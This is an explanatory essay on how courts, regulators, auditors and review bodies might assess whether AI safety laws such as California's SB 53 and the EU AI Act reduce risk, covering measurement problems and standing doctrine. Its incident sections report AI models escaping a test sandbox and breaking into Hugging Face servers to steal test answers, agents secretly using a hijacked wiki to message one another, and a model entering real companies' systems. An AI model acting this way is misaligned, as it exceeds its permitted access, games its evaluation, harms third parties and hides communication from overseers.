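# Who should assess whether AI safety regulation works: courts, regulators or standing review bodies

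## What it means for an AI safety rule to work

AI safety regulation is law meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some rules cover everyday uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Others cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build at great cost. Most of these rules are new. New York City passed one of the earliest in 2021, and New York State's law on frontier models does not apply until January 2027.

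Someone who asks whether an AI safety rule "works" could be asking about its legality, compliance or effectiveness. Legality is whether the legislature had the power to make the rule. Compliance is whether the companies bound by the rule do what it requires. Effectiveness is how far the rule reduces the harm or risk it was made to reduce, compared with what would have happened without it. A rule can easily meet one of these standards and fail another, so a good answer to one question is weak evidence about the others.

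One rule can illustrate what it means for an AI safety rule to work. It requires a company that develops frontier models to publish a safety framework, which is its plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models, and then to follow it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around this rule and points to laws or bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

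### Five laws

California enacted the rule first. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and called for an approach based on evidence about where the technology was going. That led to an expert working group and then a narrower bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. If the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must write, publish and comply with a safety framework on ten topics, including how it decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does in that case, and how it protects the model from theft. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The act took effect on 1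 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten topics, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles them, a phrase that isn't in California's text. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive incident reports and write further rules. California did not give its Attorney General comparable rule-making power.

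The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, repeats the framework duty and, from 2028, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the audit as the step that goes beyond the other two states' laws. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

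| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
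| Who sues for breach of the framework | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The European Union's AI Act, enacted in 2024, is much wider. It bans a short list of uses, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and medical devices, and puts separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models. Makers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the duties on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rest. Because the Act requires companies to mitigate risks, a European official can object that a company has done too little about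 one, whereas a Californian official mostly has to point to something the company promised and failed to do.

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated software to screen candidates for a job or promotion. They must get an independent audit of the tool for bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, but the law sets no minimum score. An employer can publish a bad result, keep using the tool, and still comply with Local Law 144, though it might still violate anti-discrimination law.

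### One rule, three questions

A developer that wanted to escape California's framework duty could challenge its legality by arguing that federal law preempts (overrides) the state's, or that compulsory publication infringes its freedom of speech. Hoover Institution (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that seeks to preempt state AI regulation, and a March 2026 legislative framework addressed to Congress. SB 53 itself gives way wherever federal law preempts it. If Congress passed a preempting law and a court held that the framework duty had lapsed, California could no longer enforce the duty. But neither that ruling nor the opposite one would show whether the duty had prevented any harm.

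Compliance is closer to what most people care about, and the wording of the law matters a good deal here. The California Legislature required a framework that "describes how" a developer approaches each of the ten topics, but it set no minimum level of safety. The developer chooses the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous and the safeguards that follow.

Suppose two developers address catastrophic risk in their safety frameworks. The first commits to withhold any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have spent six weeks trying and failing to defeat the safeguards. The second says that senior staff will consider appropriate measures whenever they judge a risk to be catastrophic. If the first company releases such a model after five weeks of testing, it breaks its own framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. The second company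 can release a similar model after a meeting without violating its framework. Ranking the companies by violations would favor the second, although five weeks of hostile testing almost certainly reduced risk more than the meeting did.

The rule may even encourage vague promises, since precise ones are easier to break. It's unclear how strong this incentive is. The maximum penalty for each violation is at most 0.2 percent of a covered developer's yearly revenue, so the penalty alone may not influence developers much, though a public lawsuit could. A developer can also weaken its framework openly. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the act doesn't require the new version to be as protective as the old one.

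Even compliance in this thin sense is hard for outsiders to observe. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, so it has an interest in the argument, but the act's text supports the objection. Under the act, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no power to inspect a company or test a model.

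The Illinois audit addresses that objection but does not strengthen a weak framework. Under the act of the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the developer's internal controls, and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) says the audits are meant to confirm that companies comply with their own standards. The company with the vague framework in the example above would therefore pass.

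California has also moved toward outside checks. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills, one on how independent organisations may assess AI systems and one creating a state registry of AI auditors. Descriptions of the first bill, SB 813, differ on what is assessed. CIO Dive, a trade publication, describes assessments of whether systems comply with state law, while the press release from Senator McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes assessments of the safety risks that systems pose. A system could pass one kind of assessment and fail the other.

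The framework duty can still be useful, and its supporters expect it to work through publicity. Once a plan is public, researchers, customers, journalists and employees can compare it with a rival's and complain if it is thin. ARI itself grants that publication gives outside experts something to criticise. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that publishes an impressive plan and ignores it risks breaking the law. If public pressure improves what companies do, the rule is effective even though its text demands little. But its supporters are predicting how people will behave, and a perfect compliance record would not confirm that prediction.

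A rule can work even when many people disobey it. Many drivers exceed a speed limit but still drive more slowly than they would without one.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without the rule. In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already been writing and publishing frameworks voluntarily. If a company follows a strong framework in 2026 and its safeguards stop a real attack, the law may deserve no credit, because the company might have done the same anyway. Showing that a safeguard works therefore does not show that the rule behind it works. SB 53 partly addresses whether safeguards work, since each developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess its mitigations. Assessing the rule also requires a fair comparison, and finding one is a statistical problem in its own right.

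### The evidence dilemma

Legislators wrote these laws before anyone had good answers about what would work. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, calls this predicament an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave society exposed to serious risks. Singer and colleagues think the danger of waiting has become easier to see, because risks that were once hypothetical are now documented, and models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

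They propose a policy they call "trust but verify", a phrase taken from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom's working group produced. Companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim about the risks and about how well their practices work. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way to collect evidence that later laws can build on. John Bailey starts from a similar position in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally wary of regulation. He favours mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

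This is a sensible response to ignorance, but it depends heavily on verification, and SB 53 provides much more fully for trust. Companies write the frameworks, run most of the tests and decide, within limits, what to redact. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the working group had already found in its report that much of the industry's transparency was performative, and had criticized "systemic opacity in key areas".

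The reporting duty has a gap too. A break-in by a model at another company's database counts as a critical safety incident only if it meets one of four definitions, which involve death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Many of the intrusions that now worry policymakers would probably fall outside them. Singer and colleagues concede much of this. They write that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and enough information about serious incidents, and they call SB 53 a first step. (Several contributors have since changed jobs. One writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, which gives them knowledge of the subject and also a stake in it.)

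Both sides of the dilemma also depend on whether a government can find out if its rules work. Acting early is dangerous mainly if a bad rule stays in force, which is more likely when nobody discovers that it is bad or when those who do can't get it changed. A government with a reliable way of finding out can therefore legislate sooner. Without one, waiting helps little, because the government still has to guess after years of collecting reports.

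### Four kinds of assessor

Courts are the most familiar candidate, and they routinely decide questions of legality and compliance. In judicial review, a judge examines whether a law or an official decision is lawful. In an enforcement case, such as a suit by California's Attorney General against a developer, a judge decides whether the company broke the rule and what it must pay. Courts consider whether a rule is effective, if at all, only as part of deciding another question.

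Regulators supervise companies and enforce rules, and some write them. Only they see certain confidential reports, so they are the best informed of the four about compliance. Many laws also require them to review the rules periodically. A regulator that evaluates rules it wrote or enforces is reviewing its own work, and has an obvious temptation to conclude that the rules are working.

Public auditors examine government agencies and usually report to a legislature. Besides checking accounts, they carry out performance audits, which examine whether an agency achieves its purpose. New York's state comptroller, for example, has audited how the city enforces Local Law 144. Public auditors usually assess institutional performance, meaning how well a regulator does its job overall rather than how it handled one case. Under the Illinois act, by contrast, developers hire and pay private auditors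 to examine them.

A standing review body is a permanent office, separate from the regulator, that examines how a law or a regulator performs. It can review the same law year after year without waiting for a lawsuit. It usually can't order anyone to do anything, so its influence depends on its access to information and on whether the law requires the government to answer its recommendations in public. None of the three state frontier laws creates such a body. California comes nearest, with a yearly review by its Department of Technology. Governor Newsom's office (2025) presented this as a way to keep the law up to date, but the statute limits the review to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers.

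## How to measure whether a rule reduces risk

Whoever assesses an AI safety rule has to check whether it changes what companies do, whether that change makes incidents rarer or milder, and whether that leads to less harm. Any of these steps can fail. Suppose a law requires developers to cut models off from the internet while testing the models' hacking ability. A developer might ignore the law, or it might comply by building a barrier that its models can get through. Even if the barrier holds, thieves might steal a model and use it to do damage.

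Company behaviour is the easiest link to observe. An assessor can read a safety framework or check whether a test took place. But much of what matters is judgement, which leaves less evidence. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and no law compels them to disclose that these were choices. Two companies can both report that they tested for a danger even if one stopped at the first reassuring result.

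Incidents are closer to harm, but their number also depends on how much people use AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes a case study of chatbots and self-harm in which estimated incidents rose but use rose much faster, so the estimated risk per use fell. A parent deciding whether a chatbot is safe wants the rate per use, whereas a health ministry also needs the total. The paper also recommends subtracting any harm that AI prevents, for instance by replacing something more dangerous.

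The rule is meant to reduce harm. Surveys and company data can sometimes measure the harm from everyday uses of AI. With frontier models, the harm that most worries legislators is a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so there are no cases to count.

*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends that assessors write down in advance how each harm arises, where a rule could interrupt it, and what evidence would separate one explanation from another. This makes it harder to claim success later by pointing to whatever improved. If an assessor predicted fewer escapes from test environments but found only longer safety documents, the rule has changed behaviour but has not yet been shown to affect incidents.

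### The missing comparison

Researchers call what would have happened without the rule the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so an assessor needs a stand-in. A drug trial creates one by randomly choosing which patients get the drug. The untreated group then shows roughly what would have happened to the treated patients without it.

Some AI rules leave out a natural comparison group. New York City's Local Law 144 binds employers in one city, so an assessor could compare them with similar employers elsewhere. California's SB 53 is much harder to assess because it bound every large frontier developer on the same day. The companies it left out have less revenue or train smaller models, so they make a poor comparison.

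Comparing California with other places doesn't help much either. A developer usually builds one model and sells it around the world, so any precaution it takes because of California's SB 53 also protects people in Texas and Japan. If incidents fell equally in California and Texas, the rule might have worked in both or in neither. New York's later starting date doesn't help much more, since its safety framework requirement will mostly apply to companies that California's law already covers.

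The remaining option is to compare the same companies before and after the rule. This would be reasonable if little else had changed, but models have become far more capable in the meantime. Suppose break-ins by AI models rise from five to eight in the year after a rule takes effect. Without the rule there might have been twenty, or the same eight, so the comparison can't show whether the rule reduced risk.

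Legislators could create a comparison by drawing lots to decide which developers must hire an auditor in the first year and which in the second. This would be fairer than any comparison available now, but still weak. With eight developers, four in each group, one bad year at a single company could hide any effect of the audits.

### What rare events can show

Even with a perfect comparison, a small number of incidents carries little information. Three calculations with invented figures show how little.

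Suppose a rule halves serious incidents, from an average of 4 a year to 2, and an assessor compares periods of equal length before and after it. If the rule had done nothing, each incident would be equally likely to fall in either period. Because the rule halved the rate, about two thirds of incidents will tend to fall in the earlier period. Detecting the effect is therefore like distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads two times in three.

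Statisticians conventionally accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none. They also want an 80% chance, called 80% power, of detecting an effect that is real. On the usual approximation, the number of incidents required is:

n = [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 68

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and 80% standards. One year before the rule and one year after it together yield six incidents, so reaching 68 takes about 11 years on each side. For a law that took effect in January 2026, the assessor would need records going back to about 2015, when OpenAI was founded, and would not have an answer until around 2037.

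Stopping early doesn't solve this. With three years of data on each side, the expected counts are 12 incidents before the rule and 6 after, but even if the rule had no effect, 18 incidents would split at least that unevenly nearly a quarter of the time. The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent. One software flaw can let several models out, and clusters like that increase the number of years needed.

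Suppose no catastrophe occurs in the three years after a rule takes effect. If catastrophes happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3λ). That chance falls to 5% when λ is about 1, so three years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one a year.

Under the "rule of three", if no catastrophe occurs in T years, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/T a year. Three years without a catastrophe therefore give an upper limit of about one a year. Few people believe the true rate is close to that, but their reasons have to come from other evidence. Ruling out a rate of one catastrophe a decade would take 30 years without one, and ruling out one a century would take 300. There were no catastrophes in the years before the rule either, so the record cannot show that the rule made a difference.

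Suppose a rule cuts the true number of incidents from 100 a year to 50, while the share that companies report rises from 30% to 60%. The authority would receive 30 reports in both years, so the rule would seem to have had no effect.

A fall in reporting can also make an ineffective rule look successful. If true incidents stay at 100 and companies become half as willing to report them, the count falls from 60 to 30. This is a likely problem with AI laws, because the same law often contains both the safety duty and the duty to report. The reporting rate then changes at the same time as the safety rule, when the assessor needs it to stay constant for a fair comparison.

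An assessor who can estimate the reporting rate can correct for it. One way, which ecologists use to count fish, is to compare two separate sets of observations. Suppose outside researchers find 20 incidents on their own, and 12 of them also appear in companies' reports. This suggests that companies report about 60% of incidents, so 30 reports would imply about 50 incidents. If researchers and companies are both more likely to pick up conspicuous incidents, this method will overestimate the reporting rate and underestimate the number of incidents.

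### What researchers have measured so far

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026) is the most direct attempt to test AI laws against real incidents. It examined whether the duties that apply once a system is in use leave any visible evidence when the system fails. The study began with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 after removing deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, among other things.

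Software then searched the reports for signs that companies had followed nine provisions from the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (the GDPR), and a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency. In 77.1% of incidents, the search found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires of suppliers of high-risk systems. Among the incidents to which the reporting duty in Article 73 would apply, it found no evidence in 82.9% that the company had reported the incident. Companies withdrew or suspended the system in 57.5% of cases, but typically after the harm and under outside pressure.

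The 77.1% and 82.9% are not failure rates for the AI Act. According to the European Commission, most provisions on high-risk systems were due to apply only from August 2026 or August 2027, so the companies in the sample were not yet under either duty. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the recently adopted AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has since postponed the main high-risk requirements. A company could also have monitored its system carefully without any journalist mentioning it.

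Companies' own monitoring caught only 24 of the 480 incidents. The software classed 21 of those 24 as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with about 24 of the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on this result, but they warn that the group of 24 is small, that companies with good monitoring may be better run overall, and that the database probably misses problems that companies fixed quietly.

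The software judged compliance with Article 72 partly by how an incident came to light, so discovery by internal monitoring counted in a company's favour. The method itself therefore produces some of the contrast. Every case in the sample is also a failure, so to learn whether monitoring prevents failures, a researcher would need to know how many monitored systems ran without one.

The study is better evidence of how little outsiders can see of companies' compliance. For 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which the GDPR applied, the public record contained too little information to classify the company as compliant or non-compliant.

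*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) avoids the problem of missing outcomes by grading what governments have written. The framework is designed to compare seven countries and the EU. An evaluator collects a government's AI laws, strategies and guidance up to a fixed date and assesses them under 25 criteria. Each criterion has several parts, which the evaluator scores from 1 (a search finds no relevant provision) to 5 (the provision is comprehensive and specific). If the evidence doesn't settle whether a provision exists, the evaluator marks that part "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1.

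One of the five categories, "Effectiveness and Feasibility", includes whether the regulator has staff and authority, whether the rules are clear, and whether anyone can enforce them. Prabhakar and colleagues define effectiveness here as readiness before any outcome is seen, so a government could in principle get the top score in this category on the day it passes its law. They state that a high score is not evidence that a policy caused anything.

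The framework may still help later assessors. Its measurability criterion rewards policies that state their objective, record a baseline, choose an indicator and assign somebody to publish the results. A government that did all this before its rule took effect would spare an assessor much of the guesswork described above. So far, Prabhakar and colleagues have illustrated the scoring only briefly. For example, the AI Act would get a 5 for legal force, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would get a 2. Nobody has yet tested whether independent evaluators would score a complete set of national policies similarly.

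### How an incident can escape the count

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Researchers had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later.

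The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Yet lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). But the duty covers providers of models on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI has said that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, and that the gap is structural because developers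 run their most demanding tests before release.

Others read the Act more broadly. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that it may cover models a company uses only internally. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though it's unclear whether an accidental escape counts as such testing. The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use "might" count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

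OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, but another company that read the Act more narrowly could have kept quiet, which makes the Act harder to assess. The question of what companies must report will keep coming up. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google has said one of its Gemini models got into the systems of three real companies during a test. In October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), while the scope of the Act was still in doubt.

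The narrow definitions in SB 53 leave a similar gap. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably did not trigger that act's reporting duty either, since the only definition that might fit covers a model deceiving its developer. As they point out, it often takes a detailed report to find out whether that happened, so the law makes reporting depend on information the report was supposed to provide.

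An incident can also go uncounted because it did no obvious damage. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences, which DLA Piper (2025) lists as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI eventually filed an incident report, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that there is no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm.

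Outside researchers, and not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the wiki. A company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

These losses multiply. Suppose a company notices 80% of its incidents, its staff recognise half of those as serious, and its lawyers believe the law covers three quarters of the ones staff recognise. The company then reports 30% of its incidents to the authority. If the Commission made it clear that Article 55 covers internal models, the lawyers might treat all the recognised incidents as covered. Reports would then rise by a third without any model becoming more dangerous.

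### Substitutes and how they mislead

Since serious incidents are few and the count is unreliable, an assessor will probably have to rely on near misses, tests of safeguards and inspection findings.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than serious incidents, so a change in their rate can be detected sooner. If they fell from 40 a year to 20, an assessor could detect the change with little more than a year of data before and after the rule, compared with 11 years for the rarer incidents above. Near misses can also give warning of a serious incident. According to TNW, an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet from their sandbox in late May, some weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and staff decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks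 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

But a near miss leaves no victim to complain, so the count depends even more on how hard a company looks for them. A developer that installs better monitoring will seem more dangerous because it detects more near misses. Near misses and disasters can also have different causes. If a rule eliminated the clumsy escapes that staff catch within an hour but not the rare skilful ones, near misses might fall steeply while the risk of a disaster barely changed.

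Testing safeguards has a different advantage, since a tester can run a real experiment by attacking the same model with and without a safeguard. But the result depends on what the tester counts as a failure. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, succeeded 40% of the time by a conventional measure and 0% when only potential for real-world harm counted. A regulator that adopted the conventional measure could penalise a model that was safe in practice.

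A test also provides little evidence about conditions the tester left out. OpenAI's researchers had switched off the filters that its public products use to block dangerous hacking, because they wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Those filters could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, however well they performed in tests.

Inspection findings depend less on what a company chooses to disclose, because officials examine its documents or models themselves. For frontier models, this evidence barely exists yet. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

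Inspection findings will be hard to interpret. Like lawsuits, inspections usually produce a selected sample, because officials go where they already suspect a problem. Recorded violations may rise because companies have become careless or because inspectors have improved, and they may fall because companies have learned which documents inspectors ask for. Inspecting some companies or models at random would reduce the selection bias, but it wouldn't supply a baseline, because the power to inspect usually arrives with the rule. Nobody knows, for example, what the AI Office would have found if it had inspected companies in 2025.

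## Why courts judge cases and not general performance

Courts rarely get to decide whether an AI regulator reduces risk, even though judges can order people to hand over evidence and obey a ruling. A public-law claim is a lawsuit against a government body over how it uses its powers. The claimant must have a personal stake, identify a decision to attack, prove the case on limited evidence, and ask for something a court can order. A challenge to a regulator's general performance can fail on any of these requirements.

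Suppose Congress creates a federal agency to enforce a duty like California's, under which frontier developers publish safety frameworks and follow them. Three years later, a nonprofit concludes that the agency accepts vague frameworks, seldom investigates anyone and has probably made nobody safer. It sues in federal court. (State courts apply their own rules to state agencies, and some are more generous about who may sue.)

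### Who may sue

The nonprofit first needs a right to sue, which US lawyers call "standing". It must show an actual or imminent injury that the agency caused and that a court order would probably remedy. Believing that the agency is useless doesn't count as an injury, even if the belief is correct.

In *Lewis v. Casey* (1996), Arizona prisoners complained that poor law libraries and legal help deprived them of access to the courts. The trial judge agreed and ordered detailed changes throughout the state's prisons. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the order because the prisoners had to show widespread actual injury to challenge the whole system, such as people losing valid claims because they couldn't get legal help, and the trial judge had identified only isolated instances.

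The Federalist Society's *Lewis v. Casey*, a commentary that welcomes the ruling, quotes the Court's main reason, which is that judges give relief to people whom the government has harmed or is about to harm, while the elected branches shape institutions so that they comply with the law. That distinction would disappear if people could sue merely because they were subject to an institution that was "not organized or managed properly". The nonprofit makes almost exactly this complaint about the AI agency.

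A person with a real injury would do only somewhat better. If an escaped AI model stole a woman's medical records, she would still have to show that a stricter agency would probably have prevented the theft, which requires the same missing comparison for a single event.

Even a measurable loss may not be enough when the complaint is that the government enforces too little. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Texas* (2023) concerned the Secretary of Homeland Security's 2021 guidelines on which noncitizens to arrest and deport first. The Regulatory Review's *Standing and Vacatur in U.S v. Texas* explains that officers were to prioritize suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent arrivals. Texas and Louisiana objected that under the Immigration Act the department "shall" act against a much wider group. They said the narrower policy cost them money, for instance in jails and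 public services. A district court set the guidelines aside nationwide.

The Supreme Court held 8–1 that the two states had no right to sue, though three of the eight justices gave different reasons from the majority (SCOTUSblog, *United States v. Texas*). Ray (2023) writes in *United States v. Texas, Explained* that the states' injuries were not "cognizable", meaning that courts do not recognise them as grounds for a lawsuit, because courts traditionally defer to the executive about whom to prosecute. A state that spent money cleaning up after AI incidents could lose for the same reason if it sued our imaginary agency for investigating too few developers.

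English courts are much more relaxed about who can bring a case. A claimant needs only a "sufficient interest" in the matter, and judges often accept that a serious campaign group has one. In 1994 the High Court let the World Development Movement, a pressure group with no money at stake, challenge British aid for a dam in Malaysia, and the group won. An English version of the nonprofit would probably pass this test but fail at a later stage.

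EU law makes it hard for private parties to challenge a general rule. The leading case is *Plaumann v Commission* (1963). Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, challenged a European Commission decision refusing to let Germany lower its customs duty on the fruit. The decision was addressed to Germany, and the Court of Justice held that anyone else could challenge it only if it affected them because of characteristics peculiar to them or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. Plaumann lost, even though the duty was costing it money, because any business could start importing clementines.

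Since 2009 private parties have been able to challenge some lower-level EU rules more easily, but the *Plaumann* test still applies to legislation such as the AI Act. Under this test, the more people a weak law endangers, the harder it is for any one of them to show that the law singles them out. In 2021 the Court of Justice turned away families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji who argued that the EU's climate target for 2030 was too weak to protect them. The Court reasoned that climate change might affect each family differently, but that this did not distinguish them from everyone else whom the legislation concerned. People in their position can ask a national court to refer a question to the Court of Justice, but only about whether an EU law is valid.

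An AI company can challenge a fine in court more easily than outsiders can challenge lax enforcement, because the fine is addressed to the company. Courts therefore hear far more complaints that a regulator has been too harsh than that it has been too lax, which makes their judgments a badly skewed sample for assessing the regulator.

### What the claim may attack

Even if a judge accepts that the nonprofit may sue, the nonprofit must identify a specific decision to challenge, and the way the agency supervises developers does not count as a decision.

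In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court established that courts judge cases and not an agency's general performance. Congress had told the Department of the Interior to review old restrictions on the use of public land. The Bureau of Land Management did this under what was called its "land withdrawal review program". The National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group, said that the bureau was breaking the law throughout the programme and opening land to mining. It relied on two members who used land "in the vicinity" of areas covered by two of the bureau's decisions.

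The group lost five to four. The majority found the members' statements too vague because they didn't specify which parts of an enormous territory the members used. It also held that the "program" was only a name for about 1,250 separate decisions and future ones. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the federal law on challenging agencies, a claimant has to contest a particular "agency action" that causes harm. The majority replied "Perhaps so" to the allegation that violations were rampant, but said that anyone seeking "wholesale improvement" should go to the department or to Congress. Even a group with evidence of widespread illegality therefore had to proceed case by case, and the AI nonprofit alleges only poor results, not illegality.

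Under *Lujan*, someone harmed by a single agency rule that applies to every case can still challenge it, and the whole programme may change as a result. If officials have written guidance to accept vague frameworks, the nonprofit would therefore do better to challenge that guidance than the pattern of acceptance.

A challenger might argue instead that the agency has failed to act. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a claim, about off-road vehicles in Utah, in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). The law required the Bureau of Land Management to keep certain areas suitable as wilderness. Environmental groups said the Bureau was letting vehicles damage these areas and hadn't done the monitoring promised in its own plans.

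The Court ruled unanimously against the groups. A judge can compel an agency only to take a "discrete" action that the law requires, such as issuing a regulation by a deadline. The law required the bureau to protect the wilderness but let it decide how. A statement in a plan that the bureau "will" monitor an area was not normally a binding commitment either. The justices predicted that if courts enforced such statements, the bureau would write vaguer plans. California's SB 53 may give AI developers the same incentive.

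Weak enforcement is even harder to challenge. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) began when prisoners awaiting execution in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to intervene. The states planned to execute them with drugs that the FDA had approved for medical uses but never for executions, and the prisoners feared a slow and painful death. The FDA refused to intervene.

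The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a regulator's decision not to enforce. A regulator has to consider whether someone broke the law, whether it would win the case, and whether its staff could do more good elsewhere, and it knows more about these questions than a judge does. A regulator that declines to act also isn't using force against anyone. Congress can override the presumption by writing guidelines on when the regulator must enforce. The justices acknowledged that regulators may lack vigour, but said Congress should decide whether courts should correct this.

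Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but thought the presumption against reviewing refusals to enforce contradicted the rule of law. He would have let judges review those refusals, while deferring to an agency that was choosing how to spend limited resources. An ineffective AI regulator could usually defend itself by citing limited resources too, since almost every regulator is short of staff.

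The Court left open what should happen if a regulator adopts a policy so extreme that it amounts to abdicating its duties. *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney* (Sunstein, 1985) offers several grounds on which judges could still overturn a failure to enforce. But abdication is difficult to prove, even in a field as dangerous as nuclear power. A brief from the U.S. Department of Justice describes a case in which a court of appeals refused to review the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decision not to take enforcement action, and rejected the argument that the commission had abdicated its responsibilities. An AI agency that investigates a few developers every year, however badly, would be further from abdication than one that had stopped investigating.

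### What the judge sees

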